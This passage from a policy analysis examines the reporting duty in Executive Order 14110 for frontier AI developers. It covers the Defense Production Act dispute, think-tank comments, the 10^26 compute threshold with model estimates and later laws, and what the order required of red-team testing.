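The duty to report would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the country. The term "company" included universities and research centers. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

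BIS also revised the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters. But it dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data center, so a company could no longer avoid reporting a fast cluster by spreading it over several buildings. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use." If so, the red-team results that companies had sent in were probably from models that were unfinished or below the threshold.

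The rule seems never to have become final. The Commerce Department still described it as a proposal in late October 2024, less than three months before Trump revoked the order, and there is no public trace of a final rule. The copy of the survey regulations on BIS's website also doesn't cite Executive Order 14110 as a source of authority, which the amended version would have cited, though that copy could be an old one. Companies had answered a survey by the time the order was revoked, but apparently never had to report quarterly.

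### The fight over the Defense Production Act

Opponents of the duty mostly attacked its legal basis. In November 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, asked the department for records explaining why it had invoked the 1950 law. The foundation sued for the records on the day BIS issued the survey, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach* (2024).

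At a budget hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to Raimondo that Congress had meant the law for securing munitions in wartime and that the AI developers had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that "it's not tanks and missiles" but that AI, chips, satellites and drones were the modern equivalent. The exchange comes from an opponent's account, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), which also argues that the law exists to raise production when the country is short of something it needs for defense, and that nobody was short of AI.

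BIS gave a better answer in the proposed rule than Raimondo gave at the hearing. The Defense Production Act separately lets the president collect information for studies of how well American industry can support national defense, and BIS routinely runs such surveys. Makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI, so the government wanted to know who was building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

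This largely answers the point about shortages, because a study doesn't require a shortage. It is a less convincing reason for an open-ended duty to report tests of whether a model can copy itself. A military buyer would want those results, but so would anyone worried about risks to the public, as the order's drafters plainly were. No court appears to have ruled on the question before the repeal.

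Senator Ted Cruz objected to the duty in a letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released that July. He called the reporting requirements "expansive, invasive, and novel" and complained that Congress had never expressly enacted them. Most of the letter was about staffing. Cruz suspected outside groups of steering AI policy by paying the salaries of people on loan to federal agencies, and he named Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, which is CSET's main funder. Cruz didn't mention CSET, but this connection would have drawn any CSET defense of the duty into the dispute.

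### CSIS expected both resistance and better behavior

In their CSIS commentary, Lewis, Benson and Frank predicted that companies would resist the duty to report and claim that it would expose their trade secrets. They thought it would still encourage developers "to consider more seriously the net effects of their products." They also saw it as an example of the administration's habit of merging economic and trade policy with national security, which they had criticized as "mission creep."

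The second point mildly defends the duty by giving a reason for it. It is also a prediction without evidence, and it is hard to check because the reports are secret. It is plausible enough, since a company that must send its test results to the government has a reason to look at them carefully. But the interim duty covered only tests that a company had run, so a nervous company could also have responded by testing less.

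The proposed rule supports what Lewis, Benson and Frank wrote about mission creep. BIS had to present safety tests as facts about defense suppliers, and it noted that the law treats the international competitiveness of American industry as part of its capacity for defense. They might not have objected, since they added that in a more decentralized and digital world this merging of competitiveness and defense "may prove prescient over time". They were uneasy about the trend but did not want the reporting duty removed. They did not discuss whether the Defense Production Act could support the duty.

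### CSET asked who would read the reports

Baker's post for CSET described the duty as part of "a new effort to monitor and (possibly) regulate" the largest models. The "possibly" was justified because the order did not say what would follow an alarming report, an omission that had puzzled Toner.

Her one practical demand was that whichever office received the reports be "properly resourced to evaluate" them. She was right to raise this, because BIS estimated in the proposed rule that companies would spend 5,000 hours a year on their answers but gave no figure for the officials who would read them. Cruz's letter lists 39 new posts that the Commerce Department had requested for AI work, none of them at BIS: 33 at NIST, three at a telecommunications agency, and three in the department's own technology office.

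BIS staff also had the wrong kind of experience. They usually survey companies about employment, supply chains, finances and production. Judging whether a company has properly tested a model's knowledge of pathogens takes different skills, which the Commerce Department was building at the new AI Safety Institute inside NIST. The proposed rule doesn't mention the institute, which had begun testing models before release under agreements with two developers.

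Baker advised on how to carry out the duty but did not argue for the duty itself. CSET could have taken an institutional position when BIS asked for comments in September 2024, as it had done in January on BIS's chip controls. No comment on the proposed rule from CSET or CSIS has come to light, though the docket, BIS-2024-0047, may hold one that was never published elsewhere. CSET had answered at least four other requests from agencies in the previous year, so its apparent silence could mean that the duty was a low priority. It could equally mean that the right people were busy during the 30 days BIS allowed.

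### What other groups told BIS

Three nonprofit groups that work on AI risk supported the rule. The Center for AI Policy endorsed the quarterly schedule in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have ended the argument over the Defense Production Act. It shared Baker's concern about resources and suggested that BIS meet regularly with the Pentagon's AI office. It also warned that reporting would not guarantee responsible behavior, since a company could file its reports and still rush out a poorly tested model.

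The Future of Life Institute wanted much more information than BIS had proposed to collect. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, asked on its behalf for:

- notice within one week when a model showed an unforeseen and dangerous ability;
- the raw data from red-team tests, because companies tend to report averages, and a single success at designing a weapon matters more than the average;
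- anonymous profiles of the testers, including their expertise and any financial ties to the developer;
- a confidential channel for employees who thought their company's report was wrong;
- a national registry of large collections of AI chips, to check what companies said about their computing power.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had similar worries about timing and relying on companies' own accounts. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS proposed extra reports after sudden breakthroughs and a voluntary reporting channel for employees and outside experts. It also wanted BIS to pass safety-critical information to other bodies that could use it, and perhaps to become a clearing house for it.

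The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, objected to the workload and asked for annual reports, because each one would need work from engineers, testers, forecasters and lawyers. It divided BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies, concluded that BIS expected each to spend at most 333 hours, and said its members thought this too low. But 333 hours was the lowest average, not the maximum, because 15 was the highest number of companies that BIS thought might be covered. With five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours.

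The Chamber also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, which was a fair question because the proposed text is muddled on this point. The Chamber wanted the reports kept confidential, secure and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Lewis, Benson and Frank had predicted this concern, but it took up only a short paragraph at the end of the letter, and BIS had already promised confidentiality.

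The Center for Data Innovation, a branch of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accepted in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* that data on the AI industry would help the government. But it disliked using compute as the trigger for reporting, and it thought the questions about ownership were a poor fit for open-source projects. Informal contributors in several countries may build an open-source model together, and it is often unclear who owns the model or who should report how it is protected.

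So even these two critics wanted a lighter or better-targeted duty and did not ask BIS to drop it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation did ask BIS to drop it, in a comment of 7 October announced on Americans for Prosperity's *Defense Production Act* page. Since business groups were willing to accept some reporting, it would hardly have been radical for CSIS and CSET to support the duty.

### A target for hackers

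The most serious practical objection came from another Washington research center, Brookings, within a month of the order. *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023) argues that a foreign government could exploit the information companies had to report if it stole it. Descriptions of how companies protected their models' weights would give it a guide to breaking into them, and the locations of their largest clusters could give it a list of targets for an attack on American computing.

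The Brookings commentary advises the Commerce Department to assume that foreign states will steal whatever it collects, and therefore to accept very general answers. As evidence that officials may not protect such valuable information well, it cites the theft in the mid-2010s of personnel records on tens of millions of people from the federal Office of Personnel Management, and a breach that had just exposed the data of about 1.3 million people in Maine.

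BIS conceded part of this in the proposed rule, where it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The legal ban on publication would not stop spies from stealing the information, and the plan to have companies email their notices was not reassuring. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform, which would protect reports better on their way to BIS than after they arrived.

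General answers would have been a problem too, because an official who learns only that a company takes "appropriate" precautions can't tell whether a thief could copy its model. BIS said it needed to judge that before the military relied on a model. Sending the government raw test data, as the Future of Life Institute requested, would have been even riskier, because records of successful attempts to get dangerous help from a model are themselves dangerous. A sensible compromise might have been to let officials inspect the most sensitive material at the company and keep no copy. Neither center discussed the hacking problem in its first commentary on the order.

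### CSET's own plan for compulsory reporting

CSET researchers did argue for making companies report to an outside body, but on harm that AI had caused. Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Frase (2023), in *AI Incident Collection*, compared three ways of gathering reports of such harm. In a mandatory system, the law requires organizations to report certain incidents. In a voluntary system, organizations choose whether to report and receive guidance on how to do it. In a citizen system, the public, journalists and watchdog groups can submit reports.

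CSET (2024) compared mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting in its February comment to NIST. Mandatory reports are consistent but burdensome, and a fixed form may not suit new kinds of incident. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but companies leave out what embarrasses them. Citizens notice new harms quickly but describe them the least consistently. CSET thought the country would probably need all three, with mandatory reports for "serious or novel errors". It wanted officials to judge seriousness partly by the number of people exposed, so that a small harm to many people would count as serious.

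Dixon and Frase (2024) made the full case a month later in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which looked at how health care, transport and cybersecurity handle incident reporting. They found that New York's compulsory system for hospitals recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. They also found that between 2016 and 2021 the federal road-safety agency investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. After it ordered companies to report such crashes, it recorded 522 in less than two years.

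Both comparisons exaggerate the effect of mandatory reporting. The voluntary hospital system covered only deaths and severe or permanent harm, which are presumably a small part of all adverse events. The crash figures compare investigations with reports from years when more cars had the technology. Even so, the gaps are so large that mandatory reporting probably explains a good part of them.

Dixon and Frase recommended that the federal government set minimum requirements for all three kinds of reporting, which agencies could then adapt to their own fields. They also proposed an independent agency to investigate serious incidents, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, and something like a flight recorder for AI systems. They credited the 2023 order with showing an intention to collect reports of incidents, but found that it mainly covered health care, intellectual property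 and critical infrastructure. Their passage on American policy does not mention that developers of the largest models had a duty to report to the government, though BIS had issued its survey less than two months before. They called the American approach "voluntary", which was accurate for reporting incidents but no longer for reporting training runs.

In January 2025, the month of the repeal, Dixon and Frase (2025) listed in *AI Incidents* what a compulsory report should contain: the harm, its cause and severity, those affected, the safeguards in place, and the company's response. Developers would also have to supply technical documents on the model and its training data. CSET presented the list as a template that voluntary and citizen reporting schemes could also use.

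The two authors wanted reports of AI incidents and near misses to be compulsory. An incident is an event in which AI leads to harm. In a near miss, harm almost happens but luck or someone's intervention prevents it, as when a self-driving car runs a stop sign at an empty crossing. They preferred voluntary reports for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that haven't yet led to any event. They left out hypothetical risks, for which their example was easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote that such risks were important but probably needed a different approach, and that including them could swamp the system with reports.

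Easier access to those weapons was the first danger in the order's own definition of a dual-use foundation model. The two kinds of reporting therefore overlap very little:

| | Duty under the 2023 order | Compulsory reports proposed by Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A very large training run or cluster | Harm or a near miss |
| Timing | Before and during development, and after tests | After the event |
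| Who reports | At most about 15 companies, by BIS's estimate | Developers, providers and operators of AI in any field |
| A shop's face-recognition system wrongly flags customers as thieves | Not covered | Covered |
| A test shows that a very large model could help someone make a pathogen | Covered | Probably not covered |

Advance reports and incident reports each reveal problems the other misses. Dixon and Frase favored collecting reports from actual use partly because a developer's tests can't reproduce everything people will do with a system. But an incident report arrives after the first harm or near miss, which is late if the harm is an epidemic. A country worried about both kinds of problem would want both systems. The two CSET papers don't rule that out, but they don't argue for advance reports.

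Incident reporting could also cover more than Dixon and Frase included. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, identifies seven choices in designing such a system, one of which is how far a risk must have materialized before it is reported. A designer could require reports of some hazards, including a dangerous result in a red-team test, and so restore part of what the order had required.

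CSET again called for mandatory incident reports after the order was repealed. In November 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks* (Mitchell, 2025) described a new report from the center that recommended them, along with "comprehensive" tracking of the harm that AI was already doing.

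## Did they accept the compute threshold?

CSET's researchers accepted the threshold with reservations, and CSIS's commentary on the order did not discuss it. For most models, the order's reporting requirement started at 10^26 training operations. If that number was a poor predictor of danger, officials would get detailed reports on harmless models and none on some dangerous ones.

### How to count the operations

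A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a language model from the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. It then does about twice that much work to calculate how the parameters should change. That makes about six operations per parameter per token:

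training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so its developer would have had to report it. *Scaling AI* (Lohn 2023), a CSET paper from December 2023, gives almost the same figure, 1.27 × 10^26, for a trillion-parameter model with a well-matched amount of data. It puts the cost at about $649 million at standard cloud prices, though the chip price and speed in the same endnote work out closer to $890 million. A long-term contract would have cut the cost by about two-thirds, but even then few organizations could have afforded to exceed the reporting threshold by accident.

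The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, falls far below the threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so training took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, which is still below it.

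The order's reporting threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training is slower. Lohn assumed that Nvidia's A100 chip would manage 163 trillion operations per second, about half its rated maximum. A cluster running at about half its maximum speed would need about three weeks. A company that trained a reportable model on a smaller cluster over several months would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

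Developers can disagree about what counts toward a model's total training compute because there is no agreed standard, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues from the Institute for Law & AI and its collaborators. Most estimates count only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out trial runs and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. The 2023 order referred only to the computing power used to train a model, which left room for dispute over models near the threshold.

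For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of gene or protein data would have crossed it, at 1.2 × 10^23. At Lohn's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $700,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

The order gives no reason for the lower figure, but the drafters probably chose it because biological models are small. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, searched in 2025 for biological models above 10^25 operations and found none. A single threshold of 10^26 would therefore have exempted the whole field, including any model that could help design a toxin. By setting a separate limit, the drafters conceded that the same amount of computation can pose different risks in different fields.

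### CSET's criticism

CSET's most direct criticism of the threshold is in Tessa Baker's November 2023 summary of colleagues' reactions. They objected that the reporting duty would cover models "beyond the current cutting edge" rather than models with a given level of risk. They knew of no company or model that met the requirement, and thought it would probably miss risky models behind the frontier.

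They were probably right that nothing qualified. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold. But the order covered planned training, so it was reasonable to set the threshold slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models. Companies would report on the next generation of models but not on those already in public use.

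The point about risk is harder to answer. Baker wrote that the Commerce Department would have to work out what it was looking for, and that this would probably depend on "factors beyond compute thresholds alone". Her two examples were a model's scores on certain benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and how far society had come to rely on the model.

The word "alone" makes this a proposal to improve the threshold rather than drop it. The department could have acted on much of Baker's advice without a new order, because section 4.2(b) left the "technical conditions" to the Secretary of Commerce and did not limit them to computation. A benchmark score would fit that wording, but the number of people who use a model hardly would, so that suggestion might have needed a change to the order. BIS took up neither idea in its proposed rule of September 2024, which kept the 10^26 figure.

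Baker's two examples also serve different purposes. Benchmarks would help find small models with dangerous abilities. A test of how widely people use a model would find popular models, whose ordinary mistakes could hurt many people even without new abilities. The usage test fits CSET's wish for the government to watch a wide range of harms, but it would have broadened a duty about frontier models.

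### A frontier that moves

Both of Baker's suggestions had come up in workshops that CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) held in the summer of 2023. In *Regulating the AI Frontier*, Toner and Timothy Fist of CNAS drew their own conclusions from those workshops. Toner was also an unpaid member of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Staff from OpenAI and Microsoft had served as technical contributors.

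Toner and Fist noted that people used "frontier AI" in two senses. It could mean models at or beyond the cutting edge, a group that changes as the field advances, or every model above some level of risk, which would in time include models far behind the best. They thought the first definition was the more feasible basis for regulation, because the most advanced general-purpose models were so uncertain and the government needed to see how they were developing. Baker's colleagues had presented the threshold's target as a weakness, but Toner thought it was close to right.

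They gave several reasons to base a threshold on computation. It correlates strongly with ability among models of a given type, and regulators can define, measure and verify it fairly easily. Because the most computation-heavy models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, a high threshold also automatically exempts small developers.

But Toner and Fist thought a threshold was unlikely to be a complete solution for long. New methods might need less computation or use it differently. Strict duties above a fixed number would also tempt companies to count their computation in ways that kept them below it. They compared this to the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large transactions into smaller ones.

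As a remedy, they proposed combining computation with other measures, such as benchmarks, the money or energy spent on development, or the number of users. A regulator could start with a very high threshold and use these measures to cover more models, or start with a broad definition and let companies show that they deserved an exemption. Either way, the regulator would need the power to update the criteria.

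Toner and Fist also argued for the kind of reporting duty that the threshold triggered. They considered better government visibility into frontier AI "promising" and ready to put into law, unlike licenses or compulsory safety tests. They suggested that a registry could record how much computation was used in training, details of the training data, test results and security practices. They did not mention the 2023 order and spoke only for themselves, but they made a fuller argument for compulsory reporting on frontier models than Baker's post, which mainly asked that competent people read the reports.

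### CSET's later work

CSET gave its judgment on thresholds as an institution in January 2024, when it answered BIS's questions about cloud computing. CSET's *Response to October 17 2023 AC/S IFR Request for Public Comment* (2024) calls a threshold "imperfect" but "likely the best option" for spotting the development of a large model. CSET warned that a threshold set too low would give reviewers more models than they could handle, while one set too high would miss smaller models with worrying abilities. Developers were also trying to use less computation to save money, and might be able to divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total.

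This endorsement applies only partly to the duty the order placed on developers. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, but it usually doesn't know how the customer's model scores on a test of hacking ability, so computation may be its only practical signal. A developer can run such tests itself, so BIS had more options when it wrote rules for developers.

CSET's technical work gave further reasons to doubt a fixed compute threshold. Lohn used a trend reported by OpenAI to estimate how often models of increasing cost would solve a set of programming problems: about 64 percent of the time for a $10 million model, 74 percent for a $100 million model, and 91 percent for a trillion-dollar model. But a system that adapted GPT-4 for programming had already scored 94.4 percent, the record at the time. Lohn calculated that reaching that score by scale alone would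 cost over a quadrillion dollars. A threshold based on the original training run would not have reflected the improvement from adapting the model.

Lohn also described distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Stanford researchers had spent a few hundred dollars on ChatGPT's answers to improve a model with 7 billion parameters. They reported that it performed comparably to ChatGPT, though other researchers soon found that it had copied ChatGPT's style better than its substance. Lohn did not apply this to the order's threshold, but if distillation works well, developers can use a reportable model to train many cheap ones that nobody must report.

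CSET's Lohn and Musser (2022) wrote in *AI and Compute* that training computation could not keep growing for long at the previous decade's rate, and Lohn's 2023 paper found signs of a slowdown among the largest models. If growth had stopped for good, a threshold set above the computation used for existing models would have covered almost no models. But growth continued, and Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found training computation grew by a factor of four to five a year from 2010 to May 2024.

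CSET returned to the question after the repeal. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examined the assumptions behind five proposals for governing advanced AI, which did not include the 2023 order. Two of them, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and a framework by four US senators, assumed that computation was a useful stand-in for performance and risk. Narayanan and colleagues were not surprised that both came from government, because computation is commonly seen as fairly easy for officials to adjust. They warned that a false assumption could undermine a whole framework, but they did not test this one and said they would not judge the proposals' merits.

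### Silence at CSIS

The CSIS commentary by Lewis, Benson and Frank does not mention a compute figure. It quotes the White House summary of the order, in which the duty to report applies to any foundation model "that poses a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. Someone who read only the commentary would think that a model's danger decided whether a company had to report, but Baker's colleagues objected that it did not.

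The three may have known about the threshold and thought it too technical for a short piece published in the week of the order. CSIS also publishes so much on AI that it may have judged the figure elsewhere. In its early work, the closest thing to a judgment is Gregory Allen's defense of the January 2025 chip-export rule. Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that this rule also used 10^26 operations to identify the models it controlled. But Allen was mainly defending limits on chips, so his support is weak evidence that he thought the number was right for models.

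### A first filter

Pistillo and colleagues make the strongest case for a threshold. They argue mainly that a developer can estimate the computation before training begins, because it has to plan and pay for it, while benchmarks can be run only once a model exists. Since the order required reports on planned training, Baker's first suggestion could not have replaced the threshold for that purpose. It could only have added reports once a company had a model to test.

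They add that computation is essential to training, can be measured objectively, and can be checked afterward. They do not claim that it measures danger precisely, but see a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a way to update it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which their co-author Lennart Heim also worked on, similarly expects evaluations and risk assessments to follow and to determine which precautions make sense.

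This answers half of Baker's objection. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has done some paperwork and the government has learned that the model is harmless. The order forbade nothing above the threshold, so such a mistake did little harm. Transformer's autumn 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the related point that thresholds are the best available tool for reducing the burden of AI regulation, because they exempt everyone below them.

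The other half of the objection still holds, because developers don't have to report a dangerous model that is small enough to fall below the threshold, so nobody scrutinizes it further. Pistillo and colleagues accept that better algorithms could greatly reduce the computation an advanced model needs. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), nearly every major AI regulation relied on the belief that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress, and events had already undermined that belief.

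### Would tests of performance work better?

The Center for Data Innovation wanted BIS to replace the compute threshold with performance thresholds that would change as AI changed. It argued that some models that take a great deal of computation might pose little threat, while better-performing models that take less could be more dangerous. It also pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had recommended in draft guidelines that developers assess risk by looking at what a model can do.

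DeepSeek-V3 came out two months later and supported the Center's point about performance, since it competed with leading American models but was trained with far less computation. The order wouldn't have covered a Chinese company training in China, but an American company could have built the same model without reporting it.

The proposal has a gap, though, because the institute's guidelines advise developers on how to assess a model, while a reporting rule has to say who must assess one. If only test results trigger the duty to report, a company that doesn't test never has to report, and one that tests carelessly may not either. Officials would also need to agree on the tests, and Toner and Fist thought it was too early to write specific ones into law. The Center for Data Innovation itself acknowledged that the link between a model's abilities and harm can be unclear.

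The number of models also makes a pure performance rule difficult. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A pure performance rule might require all of their developers to run expensive tests just to find out whether it applied to them.

A better rule would require companies to report any training run above the compute threshold, and any smaller model they found to have one of the dangerous abilities listed in the order. The second requirement would still depend on someone looking for those abilities, but it would add little burden and would cover some of the models that worried Baker's colleagues and the Center. Baker's suggestion about benchmarks is close to this.

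### Which models crossed the line

Epoch AI identifies Grok-3 as the first model known to have passed 10^26 operations. Elon Musk's company xAI released it in February 2025, weeks after the repeal. Epoch AI published the estimates below, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the formula above.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
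| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150% |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI could not estimate the figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

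xAI almost certainly began training Grok-3 while the order was in force. A cluster at the order's limit would need 53 days to perform 4.6 × 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, and about three and a half months at half speed. The company should therefore have had something to report before 20 January 2025. Whether it did is not public.

It is uncertain how many models are above the threshold now, because Epoch AI's list of individual estimates stops in mid-2025. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 models would exceed it by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and that more than 200 would by the start of 2030. These forecasts cover only notable, publicly known models that involve a new training run. No known model met the threshold in November 2023, but the projection suggested that models above it would be common among the leading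 developers by early 2027.

That would have forced the Commerce Department to answer Baker's question about what it was looking for. It would have had to raise the threshold as the frontier moved if it wanted to watch only the newest and most advanced models, but keep or even lower it if it wanted to watch for danger, because a given amount of computation produces more ability each year. CNAS (2024) estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips, which do not change the number of operations needed, but the rest comes from better algorithms, which reduce it. The order required the Secretary to update the threshold but did not specify whether to raise or lower it.

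### Which laws use the number

Lawmakers went on using 10^26 after the order was gone, usually with something added.

| Rule | Training threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None in the interim rules | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Regulators can add models on other grounds | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
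| US chip-export rule | 10^26 for controlled models | Varied | Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Developer's revenue, for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Developer's revenue | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 training operations covers many more models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it and two with estimates above 10^26. European law also comes closest to what Baker recommended. Under the AI Act, a model above the threshold is presumed to carry systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results and the number of users.

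The American state laws use a developer's revenue instead. That protects small companies, which is one reason Toner and Fist liked compute thresholds, but it doesn't help find dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models selects them by their capabilities, using a benchmarking process that the government keeps secret. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked in the Trump White House, doubted that this would improve on the old compute threshold. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes him betting that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything "better than 10^26 flop".

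## What did they want red-team tests to cover?

The order required developers of models above the compute threshold to send the government the results of their red-team tests, but its text did not require them to run such tests. Many people, including President Biden's adviser on AI, thought that it did.

### Running tests and disclosing results

Until NIST finished its guidance, section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order, as reproduced by AGORA, required a company to disclose "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: biological weapons, exploitable software flaws, the use of software or tools "to influence real or virtual events", and "self-replication or propagation", in which a model copies itself or spreads to other computers.

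The item about influencing events is very loose. The order defines artificial intelligence partly by its influence on "real or virtual environments", so almost any test of a model connected to other software could count.

Once NIST had issued its guidance, companies would report how a model performed in "relevant" tests based on it. This is the best textual argument for a duty to test, since a company can't report performance in a test it never ran. But the order never explicitly requires developers to test a model. It told NIST to write guidelines that would "enable" developers to do so, which sounds more like help than a command. The legal basis also suggests a narrow reading. BIS defended the reporting duty as a way of collecting information from industry, and that power is a weak basis for ordering a company to run experiments.

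Even officials disagreed about whether companies had to run red-team tests or only report the ones they ran. Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order at the White House and then ran the AI Safety Institute, said in July 2024 that companies had to report "whatever red team testing that they're doing", according to the transcript in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI and a former CSET fellow, said in a podcast on Audioboom that the order held companies accountable "to make sure they're actually doing the safety tests." Kelly's description is closer to the order's text.

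Outside government, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security predicted on the day Biden signed the order that the reporting duty and NIST's standards would together "ensure that the most powerful AI systems are rigorously tested" before release (CNAS, 2023). Henshall gives both readings within two paragraphs of his TIME article, first writing that the order "only explicitly requires" companies to report results, then discussing what would happen if a model failed "the required safety tests".

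CSIS and CSET avoided this mistake in their first pieces but did not point out the gap. CSET (2023) wrote in its newsletter that developers must "disclose all red-teaming results", and CSIS quoted similar words from the White House fact sheet in its commentary. "All" is too broad for the interim rule, which covered only the listed dangers.

The gap may have mattered little for the leading developers, which had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models. A company that told the government it had run no tests would also have faced awkward questions. But a careless newcomer could apparently have reported that it had run none without breaking any rule.

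### CSET's advice to NIST

Because companies would eventually report on tests based on NIST's guidelines, anyone who influenced the guidelines would also influence the reports. On 21 December 2023, NIST (2023) asked the public what red-teaming can and cannot find, who should be on a red team, how to design exercises for different risks, and whether to test models, whole systems or deployments. CSET replied on 2 February 2024, the last day for comments. Less than two of the reply's 11 pages cover red-teaming, but they contain the most detailed advice on the subject that either center is known to have given the government.

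CSET wanted testers to attack at four levels: the model, the system built around it, the interaction between user and machine, and the setting in which an organization uses it. Its main point was that red-teaming "should not be limited to prompt-based testing", in which testers type requests into a model and look at its answers. A model that behaves well alone may fail once it is part of a product. For example, a user might find an input that bypasses a safety filter, or a model with access to sensitive data might leak it in certain contexts.

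CSET thought little was known about what can go wrong when developers build a foundation model into a larger system and give it privileges, such as permission to open files or send messages. It urged testers to prioritize these flaws, especially in systems the US government might use.

CSET also divided red-teaming into three kinds according to who does the work:

| Kind of test | Who designs and directs it | Who carries it out |
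|---|---|---|
| Internal | The developer's employees | The developer's employees |
| Internal with outside experts | The developer's employees, sometimes with advice from the experts | The outside experts |
| Fully independent | An outside organization | The outside organization |

It recommended all three for foundation models, frontier models and any AI system that safety depends on. It did not explain why, but the reasons are easy to guess. Employees know a model best, but they work for a company that wants to release it. Outsiders are freer to report problems but may not know where to look for them. In a fully independent test, the developer would provide the necessary access and otherwise not be involved.

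This went beyond the order, which did not require outside testing and defined red-teaming as often done "in collaboration with developers". But CSET was proposing content for voluntary guidelines and did not ask the government to make any of these tests compulsory.

CSET did not say how much access outside testers need. IAPS was more specific, asking in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that they have sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources. Without those conditions, a developer could call a test independent after giving an outside firm two days with a public chatbot.

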